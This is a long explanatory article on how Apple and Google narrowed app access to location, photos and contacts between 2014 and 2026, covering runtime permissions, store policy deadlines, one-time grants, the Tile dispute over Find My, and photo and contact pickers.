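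Google first set this deadline for November 1, 2022. It later moved the date to January 31, 2023 and let developers apply for an extension to May 1. Google Play emailed developers about these changes in *Clarifying Target API Level policy* (2022). Developers ended up with almost ten months' notice, or nearly thirteen with the extension. Once the rule applied, new users could get an app targeting API level 22 from Google Play only on phones with Android 5.1 or older, which could not display runtime prompts anyway.

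The required target now rises every year. Since 2023, Google has set a single deadline of August 31 instead of separate ones. Since August 31, 2026, new apps and updates have had to target Android 16, and existing apps have had to target Android 15 to remain available to new users on newer phones.

Google's posts do not give the share of apps that used runtime permissions, so it is hard to say exactly when nearly all apps did. In spring 2017, about 40% of the most popular apps used them. In April 2022, Vitaldevara wrote that the "vast majority" of apps on Google Play already met the two-year standard, and all of those would have been using runtime permissions. The share of the store's apps using them therefore probably reached 90% between those dates, a year and a half to six and a half years after release.

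### Apps from outside the store

Google Play's rules do not cover apps installed from other sources. New spyware distributed that way could still use the weaker permission system that Android had kept so that old apps would work. According to Cunningham's follow-up post, more than 95% of the spyware that Google detected outside its store deliberately targeted API level 22 or lower to avoid runtime permissions.

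Google began with warnings. From August 2019, its malware scanner, Play Protect, warned people installing a new app with a target below 26 if their phone ran a newer version of Android than the app's target. From November, it did the same for new versions of existing apps. Android 10 also warned people the first time they opened an app targeting 22 or lower. Phones in China usually come without Google's store, but Cunningham wrote that the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, Tencent and four other companies there would require a target of at least 26 during 2019.

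Android 14, released in October 2023, went further and refused to install any app with a target API level below 23. Android Developers' *Behavior changes* explains that the block is meant to stop malware, some of which targeted level 22 to avoid runtime permissions. The block applies wherever the app comes from, though a developer can bypass it from a computer for testing. Apps already on a phone stay there when the phone is upgraded to Android 14.

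Android 15 raised the minimum target SDK to 24, where it has stayed in Android 16 and 17. Bayton's *Android minimum target SDK matrix*, a reference page for people who manage company phones, suggests Google may be quietly giving up on further increases because they were unpopular. This makes no difference to runtime permissions, because any target above 22 already brings an app under the new rules.

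The block applies only to phones running Android 14 or later. According to Sharma's figures, 43.6% of devices ran Android 13 or older in October 2026, so the block covered about 56% of devices eleven years after the first runtime prompts. On the older phones, users can still install an app that targets API level 22 if they ignore any warnings.

### Removing permissions from unused apps

Google delivered a later change to older phones much faster. Android 11, released in 2020, began automatically withdrawing runtime permissions from apps the user had not opened for a few months. If the user reopens such an app, it has to request the permissions again. This helps with a weakness of the prompts, since people rarely go back to the settings to remove access they no longer need.

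*Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021) announced on September 17, 2021, that Google would add auto-reset to phones running Android 6.0 to Android 10. Google sent the feature through Google Play services, which it updates itself, so the phones did not need a new version of Android, and neither phone makers nor mobile carriers could delay it.

Google planned to begin in December 2021 and reach all of these phones by the end of March 2022, about six and a half months after the announcement. The start slipped to January, according to XDA Developers' *Google will expand the permission auto-reset feature to Android 6.0+ devices*. Even with that delay, the rollout was scheduled to take far less time than the six years or so that Android 10's location option took to reach nine in ten devices.

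The change was also easier on developers than runtime permissions had been. Apps targeting API level 23 or higher already had to handle missing permissions, so most needed no new code. Apps that work mainly in the background, such as the companion app for a smartwatch, could ask the user for an exemption. Google automatically exempted some of the apps and permissions that employers control on work phones.

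Although the reset reached billions of devices, Google turned it on by default only for apps targeting API level 30 (Android 11) or higher. Users had to turn it on themselves in settings for apps targeting levels 23 to 29, and it did not cover legacy apps. Google Play had required updates to target level 30 since November 2021, so the default covered most apps under active development. But an app that its developer had abandoned in 2019 kept its permissions by default, even if the user no longer opened it.

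Some of the newer protection still depended on the phone's version of Android. Android 12 added hibernation, which resets an unused app's permissions and also stops its background jobs and clears its temporary files. Visontay and Jiang told developers that hibernation would not be available on earlier versions.

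## How location access was narrowed to one use at a time

Android's auto-reset withdraws a permission if the user doesn't open the app for a few months. For location, Apple and Google also introduced grants that end within seconds or minutes of the user leaving the app. They developed these grants in several steps, beginning with a "while using" option on the iPhone in 2014.

| Release | System | Change to location access |
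|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | iOS 8 | Developers can request access only while the app is in use |
| September 2017 | iOS 11 | Every app that requests constant access must also accept access while in use |
| September 2019 | Android 10 | Users choose between constant access, access while in use and no access |
| September 2019 | iOS 13 | "Allow Once" appears, constant access leaves the first prompt, and reminders begin |
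| September 2020 | Android 11 | "Only this time" appears, and constant access moves to the settings |
| September 2020 | iOS 14 | Users can give an app only their approximate location |
| October 2021 | Android 12 | Users can give an app only their approximate location |
| June 2026 | Android 17 | Apps can include a system button that gives precise location for one session |

### From constant access to access while in use

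An iPhone app with "Always" access can receive the phone's location when nobody is using the app. iOS can also start the app when the phone enters or leaves a chosen area. An app with access while in use receives the location only when it is on the screen, or when a blue indicator at the top of the screen shows that it is still running. Apple introduced this narrower option in iOS 8 but let each developer decide whether to offer it.

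By 2017, almost 80% of the iPhone apps that used location let users limit access to when the app was in use, according to Apple's developer talk *What's New in Location Technologies* (2017). The other 21% gave users a choice between constant access and none. The Apple engineer giving the talk said that many of these apps used no functions that needed constant access, and thought their developers were confused. Other developers insisted on constant access because they wanted every feature to work for everyone. Some users responded by granting constant access and withdrawing it after each use. Uber had drawn complaints in late 2016 when it began to require constant access so that it could track passengers for up to five minutes after a trip.

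iOS 11 took this decision away from developers. Any app that requested constant access now had to accept access while in use, and users got the option for existing apps as soon as they updated their phones. Apple did not wait for developers to update their apps first, as Google had done with runtime permissions.

In 2019, Android 10 began asking users separately about background access, as Wijesekera and colleagues had recommended four years earlier. An app that had access while in use could request constant access later. Google told phone makers that, for apps targeting Android 10, this second prompt would appear at least 24 hours after the user first granted access, and only when the user was not busy in another app.

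### When a one-time grant ends

Choosing "Allow Once" on an iPhone lets an app read the phone's location many times during one period of use. If someone chooses it when adding their location to a message, the permission lasts while the messaging app is on the screen and for a few seconds afterwards, according to Apple's 2019 developer talk *What's New in Core Location*. The permission continues if the user switches to another app and comes straight back.

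A one-time grant can last much longer for an app that records a run. If the app starts following the phone's position while on the screen and has turned on background updates, iOS shows the blue indicator and treats the app as still in use, so the grant continues while the phone is in the runner's pocket. It ends the next time the app leaves the screen after stopping background updates.

*Changes to location access in iOS 13* (2019) explains that while a temporary grant lasts, the app cannot distinguish it from ordinary while-in-use access, because iOS reports the same status for both. When the grant ends, the app has to request access again. Apple advised developers to wait until the user repeats the action that needed the location, such as tagging another message, rather than request access as soon as the app reopens.

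Android 11's "Only this time" covers the camera and microphone as well as location. Google's *Request runtime permissions* gives three rules for how long an app keeps access:

- It has access while it is visible.
- It keeps access for "a short period of time" after the user leaves it.
- If it started a foreground service (a task that shows a permanent notification) while it was visible, it keeps access until that service stops.

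Google does not define the short period. CommonsWare's *Android R One-Time Permission Expiration Sometimes Kills Alarms, Jobs, More* (2020) reports that, in its test of a preview of Android 11, an app lost access after less than a minute in the background. In another test, described in CommonsWare's *Permission Permutations*, an app kept access if the user swiped it away and reopened it at once, but had to ask again after a longer delay. A copy of Android's code published by the e Foundation, which makes its own version of Android, sets a default delay of five seconds after the app's process ends.

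When the grant expires, Android also ends the app's process if it is still running. At the next use, the app no longer has permission and has to show the prompt again, which apps built for runtime permissions could already do.

In August 2020, shortly before Android 11 came out, CommonsWare warned that apps sometimes lost their alarms and scheduled tasks when a one-time permission ended. That would have made a reminder app fail without notice. Google traced the fault to Android Studio, the program developers use to write and test apps. CommonsWare's *Android R One-Time Permission Problem Really an Android Studio Problem* (2020) confirmed this, so the fault should not have affected people using the finished apps.

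### How constant access became a second question

iOS 13 removed "Always Allow" from the first prompt, but an app could still request constant access. A heating app that warms the house when its owner comes home would go through these steps:

1. The app requests constant access. The prompt offers only "Allow While Using App", "Allow Once" and "Don't Allow".
2. The user chooses "Allow While Using App". iOS reports to the app that it has constant access, while the settings show the user that it has access while in use. Apple calls this provisional authorization.
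3. The app sets a boundary around the house. When the phone crosses it, iOS holds back the news.
4. When the user does not seem busy, iOS displays a second prompt with the choices "Change to Always Allow" and "Keep Only While Using".
5. If the user allows constant access, the app learns about the crossing and turns on the heating. If not, it learns nothing.

The second prompt therefore appears after the app has tried to use location in the background, so the user has a better idea of what they are agreeing to. But the heating may not come on that first evening, because until the user answers, iOS keeps only the newest event and discards it if it becomes too old. Apple told developers to plan for such losses. It also let apps with while-in-use access use functions that had required constant access, such as detecting arrival in an area, but only while the app was in use.

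The lost events were a bigger problem for companies that track delivery drivers and repair staff. Tulushev and McGriff's *Impact of iOS13 and iOS14 permissions on background location access* describes the effect on customers of HyperTrack, which sells such tracking. After a worker chose "Allow While Using App" and put the phone away, the location record had a gap until the worker answered the second prompt. An app that had requested only while-in-use access could have kept tracking, with the blue indicator showing. iOS gave developers no direct way to tell whether their app was in the provisional state.

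Apps that already had constant location access kept it when users upgraded to iOS 13, according to Radar's *Understanding new location permissions in Android Q and iOS 13*. Apple relied on reminders for these apps. Every few days, iOS could show a map of where an app had recorded the phone and ask whether to continue. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report on iOS 13's Frequent Location Tracking Reminders* (2019), citing a Wall Street Journal article, reports that some users complained that the reminders kept coming even after they had repeatedly chosen "Always Allow".

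Android 11 also removed constant access from its prompts, so users had to grant it in the settings. An app must first obtain ordinary location access, then request background access separately. If the app targets Android 10, the second request shows a prompt where the user can keep the current access or follow a link to the settings. If it targets Android 11, the request opens the settings page directly, as CommonsWare's *Background Location Changes* shows with screenshots. Google's *Request background location* tells developers of apps that target Android 11 to explain the request beforehand and let users decline.

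This takes more effort from the user than Apple's second prompt, but it is clearer for the developer because Android never reports background access that the app does not yet have. Android's reminder is less persistent than Apple's. According to Google's *Request location permissions*, the system schedules a notification when an app first uses its new background access.

### Tile's complaint about Find My

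Tile sells small tags that people attach to keys and wallets. Its app needs constant access to the phone's location so that, if someone leaves a wallet in a coffee shop, it can show where the phone lost contact with the tag.

The company's chief executive was one of eight who wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about iOS 13 in 2019. They argued that as Apple moved into services that competed with theirs, "the need for a level playing field becomes ever more critical", according to a Washington Post article quoted in Boing Boing's *Apple poses a false dichotomy between "privacy" and "competition"* (2019). Apple had released a new Find My app with iOS 13, and the press was reporting that it planned its own tag.

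Daru, Tile's chief privacy officer, took the complaint to the antitrust subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in January 2020. In *Online Platforms and Market Power*, Daru (2020) said that Apple had "buried" the permission Tile needed and that Apple's reminders suggested Tile's app could not be trusted. Tile had to build a new four-step setup that sent customers into the settings. Some customers thought the reminders came from Tile.

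Tile's *Response to questions for the record* (March 2020) estimated that the number of customers with the settings its app needed had fallen by as much as 40% or more. Tile did not explain how it reached this figure, and it had an obvious interest in showing harm. The estimate also includes the effects of other changes in iOS 13, which Tile wrote that it could not separate because Apple did not share the necessary data. Tile also overstated the problem when it claimed that its app would not work whichever answer a customer gave to the first prompt. A customer who chose "Allow While Using App" could grant constant access at the second prompt, though Tile could not control when that appeared.

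Tile's comparison with Find My was more convincing. Pressing "Continue" on the "Express Settings" screen during iPhone setup turned on more than 15 location services, including Find My. Apple never sent reminders about Find My. A user who later opened it and chose "Don't Allow" stopped seeing their own position on its map, but according to Tile, the phone could still collect their location and share it with friends. To stop that, the user had to find a separate list of system services in the settings and enter a password.

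In a statement printed in MacRumors' *Tile Decries Apple's iOS 13 Location Tracking Changes* (2020), Apple replied that it "has not built a business model around knowing a customer's location". It added that people had relied on Find My iPhone since 2010 and could turn it off in a clear setting. According to Tile, Apple also argued that Find My was part of the operating system, kept location data on the phone, and had to be active before a phone went missing.

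Tile pointed out that the last argument applies equally to a lost wallet. The password requirement is easier to justify, because without it a thief could turn off Find My. But Apple could have sent Find My users the same reminders without stopping the service. Tile's argument that iOS 13 did not meaningfully improve privacy was less convincing. Tile did not sell location data, but other developers did, and Apple's prompts applied to their apps too.

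### What Apple changed

Daru testified that Apple contacted Tile only after the Washington Post reported on the dispute on November 26, 2019. Apple said then that it would restore the "Always Allow" option during 2020. On the day of the January hearing, it said publicly that a future update would let developers offer the option at setup.

iOS 13.4 followed in March 2020. From that version, an app can request access while in use, obtain it, and then request constant access. iOS shows the second prompt immediately, inside the app, without a provisional period. Both Tulushev and McGriff and WWDC Notes' *What's new in location*, a summary of an Apple developer talk, describe this change. An app that requests constant access at the start still goes through the provisional process.

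A week after iOS 13.4 was released, however, AppleInsider reported that it lacked the promised option, and Tile told the subcommittee on March 30 that Apple had not kept its promise. They may have expected "Always Allow" to return to the first prompt, but it did not. About six months after releasing iOS 13, Apple had made it possible for an app to get constant access during setup, but users still had to answer two prompts.

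The dispute over Find My continued in April 2021, when Apple announced its own tag, AirTag, the day before Tile testified to a Senate subcommittee. In a statement quoted in Recode's *Why Apple's latest gadget is catching the attention of antitrust regulators*, Apple said it had "always embraced competition".

### How far location sharing fell

The most widely quoted figures come from Location Sciences, a company that helps marketers analyse location data. In December 2019, its chief business officer said apps were collecting 70% less location data in the background than before iOS 13. A few weeks later, the company reported falls of 68% in the background and 24% while apps were open, according to MacRumors' *New Figures Suggest Apple's Location Privacy Controls in iOS 13 Are Working* (2020).

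The press reports do not give the method or the number of phones or apps behind these percentages. Location Sciences worked for marketers who used such data, so it had a reason to draw attention to a shortage, but also a reason not to discourage customers. Its January figures describe data that marketers collect, which may have changed differently from the total that apps record.

Other figures also suggest that many users limited background access. The trade publication Digiday reported that fewer than half of users were letting apps collect their location in the background. Vitaldevara (2020) wrote in *Safer and More Transparent Access to User Location* that over half of Android 10 users chose "While app is in use". Google published this figure in a post announcing further limits, which the figure helped to justify, and did not say how many choices it had counted. The Android figure counts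 answers to a prompt, while Location Sciences measured amounts of data, so comparing the two cannot show which company's design worked better.

Background sharing on iPhones very probably fell a lot, but nobody has separated the effects of the new prompt and the reminders. iDrop News' *Apple's New Location Privacy Features in iOS 13 Are Working* suggests that "Allow Once" explains part of the fall in sharing while apps were open, but gives no data on how often people chose it. A drop in sharing can also include changes that users did not want, as when a Tile customer turns off constant access by mistake.

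### Google Play's review of background access

Android 11's prompts protect only people whose phones run that version or a later one. In the same February 2020 post, Vitaldevara announced a Google Play rule that would also help people with older phones. Developers would need Google's approval for any app in the store that used location in the background. Google had found, much as Apple had in 2017, that many apps requesting this access did not need it.

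Google's reviewers would ask whether the feature was clearly valuable and important to the app's main purpose, whether users would expect it, and whether it could work without background access. Apps that sent emergency alerts or let people continuously share their location with friends had a strong case, but a shop finder did not. Vitaldevara promised that the same criteria would apply to Google's own apps, which is the equal treatment Tile wanted from Apple.

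Google soon postponed both deadlines by about five months. Its policy page, in Google's version from August 2020, already showed the new dates.

| Apps covered | Original deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New apps | August 3, 2020 | January 18, 2021 |
| Apps already on Google Play | November 2, 2020 | March 29, 2021 |

To apply for background location access, developers had to submit a form and a short video showing the feature and the notice that explained it to users. If an app had several such features, developers had to present the one that benefited users most. In *Tips for getting your app approved for background location access*, Vitaldevara (2020) warned that Google would reject a request if reviewers could not open the video.

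The review also held up useful features. Passenger's public transport apps alerted passengers when they were approaching their stop. In *New Google location permission policy in immediate effect*, the company told customers that it had temporarily removed these alerts because, without approval, it could not release any update to its Android apps, even an urgent bug fix.

Even with the delay, the rule covered all of Google Play about 13 months after Google announced it. The "Only this time" option spread far more slowly, since even Android 10 took about six years to reach 90% of devices.

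### Why Apple and Google acted

Both companies said they were responding to users. In its 2017 talk, Apple described people who had to choose between constant access and no access, and Vitaldevara writes that users "consistently" ask for more control over their location.

In December 2018, after iOS 11 but before Android 10 and iOS 13, the New York Times reported that at least 75 companies were receiving precise location data from apps. Neither Apple's 2019 talk nor Google's February 2020 post mentions such reporting, so its influence on the later releases is plausible but undocumented. The dispute over Uber shortly before iOS 11 may also have influenced that release, but this is undocumented too. Apple criticised the kind of request at issue without naming Uber.

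Regulators had less to do with the tightening. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission recommended consent for location access, but the House subcommittee's questions in 2019 and 2020 were about competition. Those questions and the press coverage of Tile's complaint put pressure on Apple to make constant access easier to grant, which may help explain the change in iOS 13.4 but not the tightening in iOS 13.

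Apple is the best-supported influence on Google. Android 10 gave users the same three choices as iOS 11, two years later. In June 2019, Apple announced "Allow Once" and removed constant access from the first prompt. Google announced both changes for Android eight months later. TNW's *Google introduces one-time location access for apps in Android 11* (2020) described Google as following in Apple's footsteps, and Android Authority's *Android 11 further restricts always-on location access to apps* (2020) called the approach "very similar" to Apple's. Google also made its own changes to the design, extending one-time grants to the camera and microphone and adding the store review.

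### Approximate location and a button for single requests

The next changes limited how precisely an app could locate someone. Since iOS 14, users have been able to turn off precise location for an app. The app then learns only that the phone is within a circular area and receives at most four updates an hour. Tulushev and McGriff give the size of this area as 1 to 20 kilometres. The app can request full accuracy for a single session if the developer states a purpose. Features that depend on detecting when the phone enters or leaves an area do not work with approximate location.

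Tulushev and McGriff called approximate location a "non-starter" for delivery and field-service companies. They recommended that, in most cases, these companies' apps stop working until the employee turned precise location back on. An employee who needs the app for work would have little choice but to do so.

Android developers had long had the option of requesting only an approximate location, and Android 12 gave users that choice too. Android approximated a phone's location using a fixed grid of squares 2 km wide. Clifford and Rulhania point out in *Redefining Location Privacy* (2026) that such a square might contain only a handful of people in the countryside. Android 17 therefore uses larger areas where fewer people live.

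Android 17 also has a location button, which a developer can place beside a feature such as a shop search. Once the user has consented, tapping it gives the app a precise location for the current session without the usual prompt. The developer can change the button's colours and shape, but the icon is fixed so that people recognise the button in different apps. On older phones, tapping it brings up the normal prompt. Apple introduced a similar button in iOS 15, in 2021.

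Google's *Minimum Scope*, a guide to the new store policy, requires the button in apps that target Android 17 and need a precise location only occasionally. A developer who wants lasting precise access has to explain why neither the button nor an approximate location would be enough. Miranda Carvalho, in *GoodBarber x Android 17*, gives the example of a shop's app that notifies customers when they come near. The button cannot support this because the customer does not tap anything.

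Google has postponed this rule too, from October 28, 2026 (the date in its July 2026 policy timeline) to January 27, 2027. Miranda Carvalho reports that developers can extend the deadline themselves by another 30 days. They can also put off adopting the button by continuing to target Android 16, which is currently the minimum Google Play requires for new apps and updates.

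## How photo access was narrowed from the whole library to chosen pictures

While Apple and Google were limiting location access, an iPhone app that needed one photo could still ask for all of them. Monstar Lab's *Privacy for Photos Access* (2020) explains that before iOS 14 came out in 2020, the prompt for photos offered two answers, "Don't Allow" and "OK". Someone who tapped "OK" to post a holiday picture gave the app lasting access to every photo and video in the library.

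### What a photo library reveals

A phone usually stores the place and time with each picture it takes. In February 2012, the New York Times reported that iPhone and iPad apps could copy a person's entire photo library once they had agreed to share the location information in photos. IAPP's *Loophole exposes access to photos* (2012), a summary of the report, quotes a developer who said an app could use the pictures to compile a history of where someone had been. By 2013 photos had their own permission prompt, but the permission still covered the whole library and all the information stored with each picture.

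In September 2017, Felix Krause, the founder of a company that makes tools for app developers, filed a bug report with Apple, *Access to photo library exposes location data of complete library* (2017). It pointed out that even a camera app that only needed to save a new picture got the locations of all the old ones. Krause also released an app, DetectLocations, that let people see the locations stored in their own library. The security writer Paganini (2017) reported the finding five days after Krause filed it, in *iOS apps can access metadata revealing users' locations and much more*.

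Krause lists what an app could read from each picture: the exact location, the date and time, the camera model, and how fast the photographer was moving. From these, an app could map someone's travels over several years, find their workplace by checking where they were between nine and five, and list the phones they had owned. It could do all this in less than a second without analysing the pictures themselves. A user who had refused the app access to their location could therefore still reveal years of it by allowing access to their photos. Krause did not accuse any particular app of doing this.

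### The picker that apps ignored

Most apps did not need access to the library. The iPhone already had a picker, a selection screen run by the operating system that gives an app only the items the user chooses. In older versions of iOS, opening the picker still triggered the permission prompt. Apple told developers in 2017 that iOS 11 would run the picker outside the app, so the prompt would no longer be needed. MacStories' *Location and Privacy*, part of a review of iOS 11, confirmed that apps could import a photo this way.

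iOS 11 also let apps request permission only to add pictures, which would have been enough for the camera app in Krause's bug report. But developers did not have to use this option, and Cult of Mac warned that an app maker who wanted people's photos for bad purposes was unlikely to.

Few popular apps switched to the picker. Suder, in *Photo library changes in iOS 14*, writes that most apps that used photos requested full access "just because they can". There were also practical reasons to avoid the picker, which had no search and allowed only one photo at a time. Apple's reviewers may also have discouraged some developers. In *app got rejected because the app does not request the user's permission*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer reported that the App Store had rejected an app for not asking permission before a user added a profile photo. The app used the iOS 11 picker, which did not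 need permission.

### What changed in iOS 14

Apple announced two changes in June 2020, more than eight years after the New York Times report and almost three after Krause's. Suder called them a carrot and a stick: a better photo picker for developers, and limited access, which users could choose whether or not the developer liked it.

With limited access, an app can still open the photo library but finds only part of it:

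1. The app requests access, and the prompt offers "Select Photos", "Allow Access to All Photos" and "Don't Allow".
2. If the user taps "Select Photos", iOS displays the library and the user marks the pictures to share.
3. The app searches the library as usual, but iOS returns only the marked pictures. The app cannot find out how many others there are.

Limited access worked in every app that requested the library, including those already on people's phones. According to Apple's developer talk *Handle the Limited Photos Library in your app*, older apps check their access with a function that cannot return "limited", so iOS reports full access instead. Android had treated older apps in much the same way when users withdrew a permission.

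In limited mode, apps lost access to albums shared through Apple's cloud service. They also could no longer create or open the user's albums, so any app that saved pictures to its own album had to change. Developers had been able to test the new system since June, but they had only a day's warning of the release on September 16, according to TechYes, and many were still finishing their updates.

The new picker lets users choose photos without giving the app access to the library. It appears on top of the app but runs separately, so the app cannot read it or take a screenshot of it. Apple's *Meet the new Photos picker* shows that users can search in it and choose several photos at once, which removed two of the old picker's main drawbacks.

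Apple's engineers said the main reason for limited access was to give users more control, because some libraries had grown to hundreds of thousands of items and people rarely wanted to share all of them. They did not mention Krause, but he marked the problem as fixed on the day of the announcement. Anyone who allowed access to all photos still shared all their locations. So did people who had tapped "OK" before the update, because, as the photo-book company Motif told its customers, existing permissions stayed in force.

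### A photo the user has to choose twice

Limited access and the picker work independently, which caused trouble in apps that used both. Suppose someone has given an app for recording wildlife sightings limited access to one photo, of a waterfall, and now wants to add a photo of a heron.

1. The app opens the picker, which shows the whole library because the limit does not apply to it.
2. The user taps the heron. iOS gives the app the picture and, if the developer has asked for it, an identifier, which is a code for finding that picture in the library.
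3. The app displays the heron but saves only the identifier.
4. When the user reopens the record, the app requests the picture from the library by its identifier. The heron is not among the allowed pictures, so the request fails.

Choosing a photo in the picker does not add it to the pictures the app is allowed to access. The app can ask the user to add it, but the user then has to choose the same photo again. A developer who ran into this called it "an awful thing to do to the user" in *PHPickerViewController in limited library mode*, a thread on Apple's forum. Someone replied that the app could still get the image from the picker's result.

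Shepard, in *PHPickerViewController & photo metadata*, describes similar tests for iNaturalist, a real app for recording wildlife. Shepard needed the date and place of each sighting and had assumed that only the library could supply them. An Apple engineer replied that the picker's result included the original file, which contained most of this information. Shepard then built a version that read the file, and concluded that the problem had come from using the picker incorrectly. An app that saves its own copy of the heron at step 2 avoids the failure, but uses more storage.

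Other developers blamed the picker itself. In *Photo Library*, one asked how to make the picker show only the pictures the user had allowed. Apple had no reason to hide the rest, since the app could not access them, but a user who had just shared one picture and then saw their whole library inside the app could easily think the limit had failed.

### Asking again at every launch

Limited access created another problem in apps that developers had not updated to support it. Someone who shared five photos with a messaging app would see only those five the next time they wanted to send one, because the app had no button for adding more.

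Apple's solution was a prompt that iOS showed the first time such an app opened the library after each launch, letting the user keep their current selection or change it. People could then add photos without any work by the developer, but the prompt often came at the wrong time. It could appear when they didn't want to add anything. If they left the app, took a picture and came straight back to send it, the prompt didn't appear because the app had not restarted, and the app couldn't see the new picture. They then had to change the selection in the phone's settings, if they knew they could. AppleInsider's *Apple fine-tunes Photos privacy in iOS 14*, written while the system was still in testing, described the settings as the only way to change it.

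Developers could turn off the repeated prompt and add a button that reopened the selection screen. Apple recommended this for apps that needed access to the library, such as photo editors and backup services. It told other developers to use the picker without first requiring library access. Suder feared that developers of large social apps would make no changes and count on most people allowing access to all their photos because limited access was so awkward.

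### How Apple corrected the design

Apple fixed some of this a year later. Apple's *Improve access to Photos in your app*, a talk about iOS 15, announced that apps with limited access could again create and use their own albums. They could also find out which photos the user had just added, so a travel diary could put them straight into a new entry. Apple acknowledged that some people thought an app that had only opened the picker could see their whole library. The settings now listed apps that used only the picker, with an explanation that they received only the chosen photos.

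In June 2023, Apple (2023) announced two further changes for iOS 17, which came out that September. The first was aimed at people who had allowed full access. The prompt now showed the number of photos in the library and a sample of them, and iOS periodically reminded users which apps could see their whole library. The reminders also covered permissions granted years earlier, which had not changed when Apple introduced limited access. 9to5Mac's *How to limit iPhone Photos app access for apps with iOS 17* (2023) explains the new controls.

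Apple was stricter with calendars in the same release. According to Apple's *What's new in privacy* (2023), after the upgrade an app that already had calendar access could only add events, and had to ask again before it could read them. Apple could have reduced old photo permissions similarly, but photo editors and backup apps would have stopped working properly until their users responded to a new request.

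The other change let developers place the picker inside their own screens, for instance as a row of recent photos above the keyboard. Many apps had built such rows themselves, which required access to the library. The embedded picker still runs separately from the app. Apple expected people to be alarmed when they saw their photos in an app that had never asked for them, so an explanation appears the first time, according to Apple's *Embed the Photos Picker in your app* (2023). The picker includes a photo's location by default, but users can remove it before sharing.

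Some developers have given up library access altogether. The photo-sharing service Glass explains in *Why don't you ask for permission to access my photos?* that it uses Apple's picker, which gives it only the photos customers choose to upload.

### Android's picker and selected photos

Google introduced these controls in the opposite order, starting with the picker. It announced the picker in 2021, according to Esper, and released it in 2022. Google delivered it to phones with Android 11 or later through system updates. In November 2022, Android Police reported that Google was extending it back to Android 4.4, a version from 2013, so hardly any phone with Google's services was too old for it.

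The remaining obstacle was that many developers had not adopted the picker. In early 2023, XDA Developers wrote that "far too few apps" used it. Many apps instead opened an older Android file chooser when users needed to select a picture. *Photo Picker Everywhere* (Rezgui, 2023) reported that Google had begun to open the new picker in its place. Developers did not have to change any code for this, but it did not affect apps that read the library directly.

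Android 14, released in October 2023, added a permission prompt option that lets users share only chosen photos. Google's *Grant partial access to photos and videos* explains that the option appears in apps that target Android 14 or later, and in apps that target Android 13 if their developers opt in. Apple had applied its version to every app at once. If an app has not adapted, Android reports that the permission has been granted but provides only the chosen photos. Like a one-time grant, this access lapses after the user leaves the app, so the user must choose again when the app next requests it. Rezgui (2023), in *Choosing the right storage experience*, advised developers to handle partial access themselves or, preferably, to use the photo picker.

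With an unadapted Android app, users therefore avoid the outdated selection that annoyed iPhone users, but they have to select photos more often. Like iOS, Android leaves existing full access in place when a phone is upgraded. The option requires Android 14, so by October 2026 it had reached little more than half of devices, as had that version's block on very old apps.

### Google Play's limit on full access

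Google also used its app store to reduce requests for the whole library. In late October 2023, it announced that apps needing photos only once or occasionally, such as for a profile picture, should use a picker. Only apps whose main purpose required broad access could keep the permissions to read all photos and videos, and their developers had to explain on a form why they needed them.

Google moved the deadline twice. The first date appears in a July 2024 copy of Google's *Policy Deadlines*, and RongCloud's *Google photo and video permissions solution* gives the extension that came with that date. The later dates come from two versions of Google's help page.

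| Timetable | Deadline for the form | Deadline with an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Original | August 31, 2024 | January 2025 |
| First revision | October 31, 2024 | January 29, 2025 |
| Second revision | January 22, 2025 | May 28, 2025 |

Google (2024) said the last change was meant "to give developers more time". Developers who missed the deadline for the form could not update their apps, and from May 28, 2025, Google could remove apps that broke the rule. The rule took full effect 19 months after it was announced. Like Google's review of background location, it protected people on older phones.

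Some companies helped their customers keep the permissions. In *Photo and Video permissions policy*, an app-building service gave customers a ready-made explanation that users needed to upload "progress images" to a community. RongCloud, a chat-software supplier, advised developers of chat apps that used photos heavily to keep the permissions and fill in the form. Neither company was necessarily abusing the rule, because Google's help page listed social apps, chat apps and sites for user-made content among those that might need photos often. But a chat app can send pictures using the picker, and a form that accepts frequent use as a reason does not separate apps that need the library from those that only prefer it.

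Google has since narrowed its examples of exceptions. Google (2025) described the typical ones as galleries and photo or video managers, and its current help page, *Understanding restricted permissions with minimum scope alternatives*, no longer lists social and chat apps. Any app, including one with its own selection screen, now has to show why the system picker would not be enough. Google has not published how many apps gave up the permissions, so it is hard to tell how well the rule has worked.

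### Applying the same idea to contacts

In iOS 18, released in September 2024, Apple let users share only selected contacts with an app, as it had done for photos four years earlier. Users first choose whether the app may access their contacts at all. If they tap "Continue", a second screen offers full access or a selection. Apple's *What's new in privacy*, from June 2024, says that this two-step prompt appears in all apps without any work by developers. Apple also provided a button for apps in which people search for a name. If the name matches a contact on the phone that the app can't yet see, one tap shares only that contact.

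The privacy argument is in one way stronger for contacts than for photos. An address book contains other people's phone numbers and email addresses, and those people have no say when an app asks for them. In the New York Times article *Did Apple just kill social apps?*, Roose (2024) gives a therapist and a former partner as examples of contacts a user might not want to share. Roose, a journalist, planned to withhold confidential sources.

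Developers of new social apps objected that they needed the full list. Instagram, WhatsApp and Snapchat had grown by matching new users with people they already knew. Nikita Bier, who has created and sold several popular apps for young people, called the change "the end of the world" for new social apps. He told Roose that contact sharing had dropped significantly at start-ups he advised, and that in some apps the number of users who shared ten or fewer contacts had risen by as much as 25%. That figure is the largest rise among unnamed companies, and Bier had an interest in the outcome. Other developers told Roose of similar declines but would not give their names because they feared angering Apple.

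Apple replied that sharing might increase, since people who would have refused outright could now share a few contacts. The blogger Nick Heer had little sympathy for Bier either, and Six Colors' *Did Godzilla just step on a bad idea?* quotes his point that people can still share everything.

Neither reply addresses the complaint about competition. An established network already has its users' connections and does not have to ask for them again, so the new prompt mainly slows down its future rivals. Apple's own messaging service does not have to ask at all, and Tile raised a similar objection to Find My. The design for photos also worked technically for contacts, but it hurt developers more. Someone posting a picture needs to share only that picture, whereas an app that looks for a user's friends finds fewer of them with each contact the user leaves out.

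Google kept the all-or-nothing choice for contacts until Android 17, which added a contact picker. In April 2026 it announced a store rule modelled on the one for photos, with a deadline of October 28, 2026. The rule covers only apps that target Android 17. Very few phones had the picker when the deadline arrived, because Google has not extended it to older versions as it did with the photo picker. Google's form lists reasons an app might need the whole address book, including one for AI assistants that carry out commands such as "Send an email to", but their developers still have to explain why the picker would not be enough.

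## How Apple made apps ask before tracking

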